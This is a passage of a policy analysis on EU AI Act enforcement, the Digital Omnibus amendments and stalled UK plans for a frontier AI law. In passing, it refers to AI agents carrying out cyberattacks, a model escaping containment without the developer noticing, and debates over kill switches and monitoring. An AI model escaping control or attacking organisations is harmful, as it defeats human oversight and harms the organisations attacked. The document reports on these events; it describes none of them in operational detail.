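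Timing is also a difficulty, because the Hugging Face attack took place in July 2026, before the Commission could impose fines. A company fined for its conduct in July could argue that the penalty was retroactive. Fines for conduct after 2 August would be easier to defend, for example if a company failed to answer the Commission's questions fully or left known weaknesses in place.

OpenAI and Anthropic may see little reason to dispute scope yet. Both sell models in the EU, so the AI Office can ask about their security and monitoring even if it has no authority over a particular test. Refusing to answer would risk a fine and look bad after a hacking incident. A company is more likely to go to court once the Commission has made a finding against it, so scope could remain unsettled for years. Punto Informatico expects the broad reading to lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission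 and the companies.

### Staff, advisers and informants

The figure of 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models is consistent with Agence Europe's report that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Even if 160 is more than necessary, the same few dozen people have to read the August replies, follow up the incidents, talk to developers and prepare any evaluations.

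The Office can draw on outside help. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says he will support the Office's work on testing and evaluating models. The Office also has support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a scientific panel of 60 experts. But most panel members have full-time jobs in universities and elsewhere, so they cannot replace permanent staff on an investigation that lasts two years.

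Before August, the Office had trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos. By May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with the company without agreeing on access, while AISI had already tested the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a different model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. British officials had more first-hand knowledge of Mythos than the Commission did, even though only the EU had an AI law at that point.

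New procedural rules should make it harder for a developer to offer only token access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand the same access that a developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights, or trained parameters. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging so that it cannot see how officials test the model. These rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission has not announced any use of them, and until it does, nobody will know whether the Office has enough skilled staff to use such access well.

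The Office has opened two other channels besides the complaints channel for companies that build on a model. A whistleblower tool lets people who work with a developer report possible violations securely. Anyone can use a general complaint tool, but it covers only providers of the AI systems that the Office supervises directly.

The whistleblower tool is the most useful of these for hidden incidents, because an employee may know about an escape that the company has not reported. It is less useful when nobody at the company has noticed the escape. The victim may then be the first to find out, but a hacked organisation can use the channel for companies that build on models only if it is one of those companies. Otherwise, it can contact the AI Office directly. The Office can also learn of the attack from news reports, as seems to have happened in some cases.

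Because the Office has so few staff, its choice of cases matters a great deal. When the powers took effect, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned against "headline-driven" enforcement. In Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), she urged the Commission not to neglect fundamental rights and risks to society by devoting all its resources to cyberattacks and loss of control. The copyright requests show that the Office has not limited itself to the incidents in the news, but its only known follow-up with particular companies concerns those incidents, which is understandable given their seriousness.

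### How long a first fine might take

The best available comparison is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission enforces that law directly against the largest platforms, many of them American, and can also start by requesting information. It has already applied the law to AI, opening an investigation of X in January 2026 over sexually explicit images made with the Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

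The Digital Services Act began to apply to the first group of very large platforms in late August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under the Act, against X, on 18 December that year. It imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, on X on 5 December 2025. Applying the same intervals to the AI Act gives the following dates.

| Step | Digital Services Act | Time from start | AI Act at the same pace |
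|---|---|---|---|
| Rules enforceable | Late August 2023 | None | 2 August 2026 |
| First formal proceedings | December 2023 | Just under 4 months | Late November 2026 |
| First fine | December 2025 | Just over 27 months | November 2028 |

The estimated date for proceedings has passed, apparently without an announcement. If the Commission opens a case in the first half of 2027 and takes about two years, as it did with X, the first fine would come in the first half of 2029. A reasonable central estimate is therefore between late 2028 and mid-2029, but it is based on a single case under a different law.

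The AI Office could move faster than the Commission did under the Digital Services Act, since it sent its first requests within about three weeks and the Commission took about seven. The Commission fined X for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising database and obstacles for researchers. These transparency failures were easier to prove than a failure to control illegal content. The closest equivalent under the AI Act would be a missing summary of training data, so the first company fined might be a little-known developer that ignored the copyright request rather than OpenAI or Anthropic.

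A serious new incident could also speed up enforcement. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Companies get at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, so the formal steps alone need not take two years.

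There are as many reasons to expect a slower process. A case about frontier safety would require officials to evaluate models that change every few months, and the dispute over scope gives companies obvious grounds for appeal. American political pressure could make the Commission more cautious. Older models also have a grace period until August 2027, which removes some early targets.

Some cases may end without a fine. Under the Digital Services Act, TikTok agreed in 2024 to withdraw a rewards scheme from the EU. The Commission made that commitment binding and closed the case 105 days after opening it. It could do the same with an AI developer that offered better containment and monitoring, so the lack of a fine would not prove that enforcement had failed.

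The date of the first proceedings is also a limited guide to enforcement, because the Commission can request information, evaluate a model and demand changes without opening proceedings. The regulation reserves proceedings for cases that may end in a fine. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations may follow, ECO reported. A formal evaluation of a frontier model would probably come before any fine, and would be the first real test of whether the AI Office can use its legal powers to evaluate models as AISI does by agreement.

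## The Digital Omnibus and the delayed parts of the AI Act

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, four weeks before the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments since the Act was adopted in June 2024. The Omnibus mainly postponed the duties on high-risk systems, most of which would have started on 2 August. It barely changed the rules for general-purpose models, but it gave the AI Office new powers over the products that developers build on them.

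### From proposal to law

The Omnibus came out of a wider effort to cut red tape. In October 2024 the leaders of the member states asked the EU institutions to act on two reports about the European economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Since February 2025 the Commission has proposed ten "omnibus" packages to simplify EU law on subjects including chemicals and defence, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

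The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), is dated 19 November 2025. According to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the delay was "not about backing down from the rules" but about having standards and guidelines ready first. The Commission at first wanted the start date to depend on a decision that these were ready, according to agentliability-eu (2026), a compliance website.

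Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, chose fixed dates instead. Parliament also wanted to ban "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and to reduce the overlap between the AI Act and older product-safety laws. Soares (2026) noted in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the debate on overlap could end with medical devices, toys or connected cars leaving the Act's framework.

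That question held up the negotiations. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the two sides had expected to agree in late April but were still divided over the list of regulated products. The deal they reached on 7 May removed only machinery from the Act's direct control. It also restored two safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. Companies that consider their system exempt from the high-risk category must still register it, and those that use sensitive personal data to correct bias must show that this is strictly necessary.

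Parliament approved the text on 16 June, replacing the amendments it had adopted on 26 March (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. The process took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force.

### What changed

Most high-risk systems are ordinary software whose use can have serious consequences. One group is stand-alone systems, including AI for recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. The other is safety-related AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Providers of both must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and have their systems assessed before selling them.

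| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly | Similar requirements under machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| AI-made intimate imagery without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban in the Act | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
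| Machine-readable marking of AI-made content | 2 August 2026 for all systems | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before 2 August |
| AI Office's remit over AI systems | Systems built on a general-purpose model by the same provider | Also systems built by another company in the same group, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines |
| Relief for smaller firms | Small and medium-sized firms, with some of it only for the very smallest | More relief for small firms, and some for companies with up to 750 staff |
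| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must take measures to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level |

The postponement is permanent for some systems, because the Act does not apply to a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin unless its design later changes significantly. This exemption was in the original law, but the later dates let more systems qualify. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus itself, explains that one unit sold before the duties begin is enough to cover every later unit of the same type and model. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the high-risk duties.

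Providers and users of AI systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI in certain large EU databases. The exemption may also matter less for software that changes often, though companies and regulators will disagree about when an update becomes a "significant" change.

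**The December ban.** A company may not sell an AI system intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general tools if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with them and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudifier apps (The Brussels Times, 2026). It made these requests under the Digital Services Act because the companies were distributing the apps, not necessarily making them. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

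The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. ChatGPT is one example. National authorities keep responsibility for some sensitive areas, including policing, border control, justice and finance. For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose daily penalties until the company complies.

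The Act's powers over models include no such right of entry, so a developer's chatbot gives officials access to its European offices that the model alone does not. They may use what they find there for any purpose of the AI Act, which seems to include a case about the model. But until the high-risk duties begin, the Office can enforce little on chatbots apart from the Act's bans and transparency rules.

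The Omnibus also gave the Office more work. It must respond within four months when national authorities ask it to investigate a system, and it is responsible for the pre-market assessment of some high-risk systems, although outside bodies will do the testing. The amended Act requires adequate resources for the Office but leaves the amount to the normal budget process, so the requirement does not guarantee any extra posts.

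Companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue get some relief, including simpler documentation, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. Most fines on these companies under the rules for AI systems are now capped at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. Fines on providers of general-purpose models are still capped at the higher of the two.

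The Digital Omnibus does not change Articles 51 to 55, which define the systemic-risk tier and set the duties of general-purpose model providers, or Article 101 on fines. It does amend Article 56, on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code through an implementing act and only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. This makes little difference to companies that have signed the current Code, which never gave them a legal presumption of compliance.

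### Whether the official reason holds

The European Parliament and Council gave late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as causes of the delay. The Act sets out its requirements in general terms, and the standards are supposed to turn them into tests that a company can run. Without standards, each provider has to work out for itself what counts as, for example, adequate accuracy. The national authorities enforce the rules and approve the bodies that certify some products.

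Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted by The Decoder, considered the August 2026 deadline practically impossible to meet. Keeping it would have left companies that were trying to comply unsure what the rules required, and many countries had no one ready to check their compliance.

In October, Andres Ojaver, a data protection consultant who teaches at Tallinn University of Technology, told a conference that work on the standards was still dragging on and that member states were still setting up their authorities, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026). This is one specialist's general assessment, not a count of finished standards. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), from November, also describes the Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk as a draft, although the Act had set a deadline of February 2026 for it.

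Germany, the EU's largest economy, now has a law that makes its Federal Network Agency the central supervisor under the AI Act, with the financial regulator BaFin responsible for banks and insurers. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025, so Germany was more than a year late.

The new timetable leaves little slack, even if everyone keeps to it. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale, three months before the first duties begin. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open their regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test systems under official supervision. Product makers have more time because their guidance is due a year before their duties start.

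The official reason, that standards were late, explains only part of the Omnibus. The legislators also weakened companies' duty to train their staff, which has nothing to do with late standards. That duty had applied since February 2025, so *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, is wrong to claim that nothing already in force was rolled back. Moving machinery into a separate law also did more than delay the rules.

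When the Council adopted the text, Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister who spoke for the presidency, gave another reason for the delay, calling the text a step towards "a more competitive European Union". If the EU delayed the rules because the standards were late, finishing the standards should end the delay. But if it delayed them because it thinks they cost European companies too much, the argument for another delay will still apply in 2027.

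### A one-off repair or the first retreat

People who see the Omnibus as a repair argue that companies could not have complied in August 2026, that legislators left the substance of the Act alone, and that the new dates will hold. Virkkunen has defended the delay in these terms. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the Omnibus neither suspends the Act nor deregulates wholesale, because the Act's basic structure remains. There is good evidence that companies could not have complied in time. Legislators did mostly leave the substance alone, except on machinery and staff training, and the new ban and the restored safeguards are hard to explain as a retreat.

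The weakest claim is that the dates will hold. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that legislators chose fixed dates rather than linking them to the publication of standards, so companies should not plan for another extension. That is sensible advice for a company but a poor basis for a forecast, because the original dates were also fixed and legislators moved them days before they were due to take effect.

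The Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky called the exemption for older systems "a loophole" and told Soares that it rewards companies for launching their riskiest products before the deadline. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave the example of a hiring system that could stay outside the law indefinitely. They are right about what the law allows, but it is harder to say how many companies will rush products out, since many will sell mainly to customers who want a system that meets the new rules.

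Critics also argue that business asked for the changes. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, counted the Commission's meetings in 2025 and found that 69% were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. They concluded that the omnibus packages came from corporate wish-lists. The figures show that business had far more access, but they do not measure its influence. Parliament and the Council also changed the proposal, in some places against what business would have wanted.

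Even if this was a concession, predicting more of them assumes that the same pressure will return and work again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, supports that assumption from the opposite side. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, finds the changes "more cosmetic than real", and says Brussels is only buying time. If she is right, the companies that wanted relief in 2025 still want it. Critics on both sides of the deregulation debate therefore have reason to expect further concessions.

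Some events in 2027 would help decide between the two readings. The repair reading would require the main standards to be ready by about the summer and the duties to begin on 2 December. The clearest evidence for the retreat reading would be a second postponement without a technical excuse, or a proposal to cut the duties themselves. A short delay because one important standard was late would fit either reading.

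At the pace of the first Omnibus, the Commission would have to propose another delay by about the end of March 2027 for it to take effect before December. A bill that changed only the date could pass faster. In 2025 the EU postponed its rules on companies' sustainability reports in under two months. If the Commission has proposed nothing by early autumn, the December date probably won't change.

As of the end of 2026, a second delay to the duties for at least some high-risk systems looks quite possible, mainly because work on standards is slow and the timetable is tight. There is much less evidence that the EU intends to abandon these duties altogether.

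### What the delay says about frontier models

We can infer little about frontier AI directly from the delay, because it concerns the rules for uses of AI, not the rules for models. The reasons for the delay don't apply to models either, since the Commission supervises models itself and the Code of Practice substitutes for missing standards.

One duty in the delayed chapter on high-risk systems also affects frontier developers. If a developer supplies its model to a company that builds a high-risk system, the two must agree in writing what information and technical access that company will get. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine, but a firm that builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model cannot rely on the duty until December 2027. Until then, Article 53 gives the firm a more basic right to documentation.

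The delay also temporarily reduces the difference between British and EU law. An employer using a hiring tool in Paris must follow the Act's bans and transparency rules and support its staff's knowledge of AI. Until at least December 2027, those are the only AI-specific duties it has that an employer in London does not. For developers of frontier models, the difference is as large as before the Omnibus.

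The Omnibus is evidence that the EU is willing to reopen the Act. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties before they had bound any company, less than 16 months after the Act entered into force. The change then took only eight months, so a forecast that assumes the Act will stay the same until 2030 would be careless.

The legislators had the whole Act in front of them during those months, and the power to fine model developers was about to take effect, but they left the duties on frontier models in place. This is some evidence that they supported those duties, but it may only mean that nobody seriously tried to cut them. The deadline for high-risk systems drove the process. The negotiators also finished before the attack on Hugging Face in July. After an incident like that, a proposal to weaken the safety duties would meet more resistance than in the spring.

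### Further changes and scheduled reviews

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027, lifting particular high-risk duties where a product law, such as the one on medical devices, already gives equal protection. Parliament or the Council can block these acts within three months. If the Commission interprets "equal" generously, it could remove a good deal of the AI Act without reopening it.

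The wider Digital Omnibus, which covers data, privacy and cybersecurity, is still going through the legislative process. It would amend EU data protection law, among other laws, and could affect what personal data developers can use. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the AI Act.

The Act also requires reviews under Article 112, which the Omnibus did not change. Each year the Commission must consider whether to amend the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, the day the duties for regulated products are due to begin, it must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers. By 2 August 2029 it must report on the whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate enforcement agency. That deadline is after the next European elections, so a new Parliament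 would deal with any proposals that follow.

Another date in 2029 may matter as much to frontier developers, because the Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold comes up for renewal. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it ends. Either can also revoke it at any time. Without it, the EU would have to pass an amending law to keep the threshold in line with the technology.

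## British government promises of a frontier AI law

British ministers were still promising an AI law while the EU was amending its own. Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto commitment to regulate companies developing the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. It had also changed its prime minister and abolished the department responsible for AI.

### The promise of 2024

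The Conservatives had also expected to legislate one day. In November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit, the science secretary Michelle Donelan told the Commons that "absolutely we will have to eventually legislate", according to The Independent's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*. She wanted to understand the risks first, and argued that a law would take about a year to pass, while the next models would arrive within six months.

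Labour, then in opposition, criticised the delay. Its shadow science minister, Matt Rodda, complained that the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a session of Parliament, included a bill on London's pedicabs but not one on frontier AI. In February 2024 the Conservative government repeated that it wanted to avoid "unnecessary blanket rules", according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper*.

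Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a passage that LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quoted back at the party. Labour left open what the firms would have to do, who would enforce the rules and when they would start.

The King's Speech of 17 July 2024 made a weaker commitment than the manifesto. It said the new government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, whereas the manifesto had spoken of "introducing" regulation. The list of bills that accompanied the speech did not include one on AI. A government can bring in a bill that it has not listed, but listed bills take priority for Parliament's time.

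### The postponements of 2025

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year. According to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025), his bill would mainly have turned a voluntary agreement into a legal duty. In that agreement, made in November 2023, nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said they would let governments test their frontier models before release.

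The plan was modest, since the companies had already accepted the principle and Britain already had a body to do the testing. Even so, in February 2025 anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration. Dame Chi Onwurah said her Commons science committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether American criticism of Europe's approach explained the delay.

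In June 2025 the Guardian reported a longer postponement. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next parliamentary session. This replaced a short bill on a few developers with a long one that would also have to settle a dispute between technology companies and the creative industries, though ministers could present it as a more ambitious plan.

Kyle's original deadline passed in November 2025. In December, a Labour supporter of the bill who advocates a ban on superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most mental tasks) wrote in LabourList that the promise had stalled "because of competing priorities". This polite explanation fits almost any cause of delay.

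### A new prime minister in 2026

No frontier AI bill followed the 2026 King's Speech. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). Burnham later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to do this, LBC reported in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

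On 7 September the government published an update on its AI policy that listed no frontier AI bill. Later that month it rejected a much stronger measure, a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that ministers also turned down a "kill switch", a power to shut off a model in an emergency, and that there had been no movement on an AI bill under Burnham.

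Ministers could reject a ban and still support narrower duties, and their statements that autumn did not settle whether they would. In his letter to Liam Byrne of 23 September, Narayan said he had not written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, but had published an article in the Times setting out the government's approach. Two weeks later, Breese said the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. If Breese was right, ministers had not yet agreed on the purpose of a law, which they would need to do before anyone could draft it.

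### Narayan's October speech

In a speech on 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not say what would make a law necessary or who would decide. His next sentence was "And we won't look to law alone", and he went on to praise British scientific expertise and institutions.

He was blunter with the developers, telling them "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control its risks, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). No law backs that warning, so a developer that ignored it would face criticism and perhaps a worse relationship with the government.

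The measures announced that day mostly concerned defence. Ministers would explore strengthening the cyber security bill, and officials would study how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the package placed no obligation on developers, contained no new power and set no timetable, Woollacott reported.

Her objection describes the package accurately. Narayan promised legislation without offering a consultation date or a draft clause, either of which would have given the promise some content. A defender could answer that better defences help whether the attacker uses an American, Chinese or stolen model. A defender could also say that a speech on national resilience was never the place to announce a developer law, but Narayan chose to raise legislation himself.

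### What Burnham committed to on 30 November

Seven weeks later Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees. He read from a letter in which AISI warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and then set out four principles:

- **Control.** AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
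- **Transparency.** Developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents rapidly.
- **Independent verification.** Independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks.
- **AI for good.** Developers should build AI for public benefit, in fields such as medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

The spoken and written versions differ slightly. According to the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Burnham suggested that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", but the Prime Minister's Office left that out of its summary the same day. This is the most demanding idea in the four principles, because an expert working inside a company can notice things that the company would not think to send to an outside evaluator.

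Burnham presented the principles as a basis for the Manchester Compact, calling them "the start of a conversation about global guardrails" in the transcript that Byrne published. When he set them out, he did not promise to put them into British law. Neither his office's announcement nor the Associated Press and LBC reports of the hearing mention a promise of a frontier AI law. Burnham therefore appears to have committed to seeking an international agreement while leaving domestic legislation open.

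Two of Burnham's remarks suggest that he might go further. Before the hearing, he acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI becomes more capable, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, drawing on Politico, reported that he also told MPs that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 before responding would be too late. If he is right, that is a reason to want national rules in the meantime, but he could also mean faster diplomacy, more testing or better cyber defences, all of which his government was already pursuing.

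Byrne pressed Burnham on whether the companies would accept the principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Burnham said he had spoken to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene. His office said he had "asked" the companies to be transparent and had offered them independent evaluations by AISI. Both remain voluntary, and a company that welcomes intervention in general may still resist a particular inspection.

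The new AI Cabinet Committee may matter more for legislation than the principles. A cabinet committee is a group of ministers who can take decisions on behalf of the whole cabinet, and Burnham will chair this one himself. Since July, it has not been obvious which department leads on AI policy. Narayan's October speech carried the names of the Cabinet Office and the business department, while the Cabinet Office issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with the department for digital and culture, among others. A committee under the prime minister can settle disagreements between those departments. But its remit covers both the opportunities of AI and its safety, so ministers who worry about growth will also be heard there.

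Asked about human extinction in the days after the hearing, Narayan said he was "incredibly worried about it", according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. His long-term answer was to build more AI in Britain, "shaped by our values", so that the country would depend less on foreign companies. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reported that he also advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks. He is not reported to have promised a bill in either interview.

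### The case for waiting

The government's best argument is that frontier AI is international. In October Narayan said that capable models "are distributed openly" and make it impossible for Britain to isolate itself. A British law also could not easily control training in California.

That limits what a national law can achieve, but it does not make one useless, since Britain could follow the EU in imposing legal duties on developers that sell in its own market. A developer might delay a release in Britain to avoid them. Ministers could reasonably decide that the economic cost of such delays is too high, but that would not show that a national law cannot work.

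Donelan's argument about speed is weaker now that three years have passed. A narrow law passed in 2024 would probably have needed amending since, but it could have given officials a right to test models and learn about incidents while they decided what else to require.

A stronger argument for waiting is that legislators may regulate the wrong thing, as the EU may have done with its computation threshold. British officials can learn from the EU's mistakes by waiting, and AISI's testing gives them a better basis for choosing duties than they had in 2023. But ministers have not said what they still need to find out or which finding would lead them to legislate, so they could make the same argument every year.

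### What has blocked a bill

The evidence about motives is thin, because ministers rarely admit to shelving a promise to please an ally. The most direct account comes from the anonymous Labour sources of February 2025. The timing supports their account, since that month the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris, and Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the summit's declaration. In September 2026 Burnham announced a new partnership with Washington to protect critical infrastructure with AI, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*, a Lithuanian news report. That partnership gives Britain more to lose from a dispute with the United States over regulation.

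Growth policy had a similar effect. Jackson noted that the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Starmer published in January 2025, made little mention of safety. She also cited a Microsoft estimate that taking five years longer to roll out AI could cost Britain more than £150 billion. Microsoft sells AI, and its figure measures the cost of slow adoption across the economy. A testing duty on nine or ten developers would cause such a delay only if they responded by keeping their models out of Britain for years.

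The copyright dispute delayed the AI bill more directly. In late 2024 the government proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, and many artists and publishers objected. The House of Lords then used an unrelated measure, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, to press for stronger protection. AI and copyright dominated that bill's last stage in 2025, when it passed repeatedly between the two Houses. After that, ministers had good reason to expect that peers would attach copyright amendments to any AI bill, however narrow. Kyle accepted this by deciding to include copyright in his own bill, but safety rules then had to wait for a copyright settlement covering music, books and film.

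Lack of parliamentary time is a weaker explanation than it sounds. Labour has had a large majority since 2024, and its ministers decide which bills get time. The Lords would also be unlikely to block the bill outright, because by a convention dating from the 1940s they do not vote down a bill at second reading if it carries out a manifesto promise. Ministers made room in the programme for the cyber security bill, which suggests that they could have done the same for a frontier AI bill if they had wanted it enough.

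The change of prime minister explains some of the delay in 2026. Burnham needed time to learn the subject, which the Financial Times, as quoted by The Week, called "largely peripheral" for him when he took office. But the promise was already two years old by then, and the new government had some experience to draw on because Narayan had also been AI minister under Starmer.

Concerns about American policy and economic growth probably explain most of the delay in early 2025, and copyright then made the bill harder to pass. Since July 2026 the main obstacle seems to have been disagreement inside the government about what a law should do. A cabinet committee can resolve that disagreement more easily than it can change American policy.

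### Where the opposition parties stand

The next general election must take place by August 2029, so another party may inherit whatever Labour does. The main opposition parties last set out full programmes in 2024, before AI agents had attacked anyone, so these may not reflect what they would do now.

In government, the Conservatives preferred to rely on voluntary testing and existing regulators at first and to legislate eventually. Their 2024 manifesto offered money for computing power and for research into safe AI, but no frontier AI law. One Conservative peer, Lord Holmes, has twice introduced his own bill to create an AI regulator, but his party's leadership has not adopted it. Since the party founded AISI, it would have some difficulty opposing the institute's work in principle.

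The **Liberal Democrats** promised at the 2024 election to create a regulatory framework for AI across all sectors, and wanted Britain to work with the EU and the United States on global rules. This was broader than Labour's promise, which covered a handful of companies. Of the three parties, the Liberal Democrats are the most likely to support a frontier AI bill, though they might try to widen it.

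Reform UK's 2024 programme did not include a plan for frontier models. In 2025 the party promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, which regulates social media and other internet services, because it considered the law a threat to free speech. This suggests the party has little enthusiasm for new duties on technology companies, but the evidence is indirect, since a duty to test a model for cyberattack skills raises few of the same objections about speech.

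Concern about AI also crosses party lines, as Mondaq observed of the parliamentary reaction to the summer's incidents. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, wrote an open letter calling for the United Nations to intervene in what he called "the unsafe development of super intelligence". Such letters show that a government bill would have willing supporters, but not how party leaders would vote on its details or whether a Reform or Conservative government would keep the law.

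### How well the promises predicted action

| Date | Who | What they said about a law | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Donelan | Britain would legislate eventually | No bill before the Conservatives lost office |
| June 2024 | Labour manifesto | Binding regulation on a handful of companies | No bill |
| July 2024 | King's Speech | The government would seek to establish legislation | No bill |
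| November 2024 | Kyle | Legislation within the next year | Deadline missed |
| June 2025 | Kyle, as the Guardian reported | A comprehensive bill in the next session | No bill |
| October 2026 | Narayan | Legislation "wherever necessary" | No bill so far |

This is a poor record, though the six rows are not independent tests. Four describe the same Labour promise at different stages, and Narayan's has had only two months. Kyle's statement of November 2024 is the most useful test because it had a clear deadline, which he missed, and concerned a measure that companies had already accepted in principle.

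Ministers have acted faster on harms with identifiable victims. In his October speech Narayan took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and for announcing a social media ban for under-16s. Voters can easily understand both, and neither requires officials to judge how dangerous an unreleased model might become. The November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled, may make frontier AI seem more like those problems. It could also continue to push ministers towards better cyber defences.

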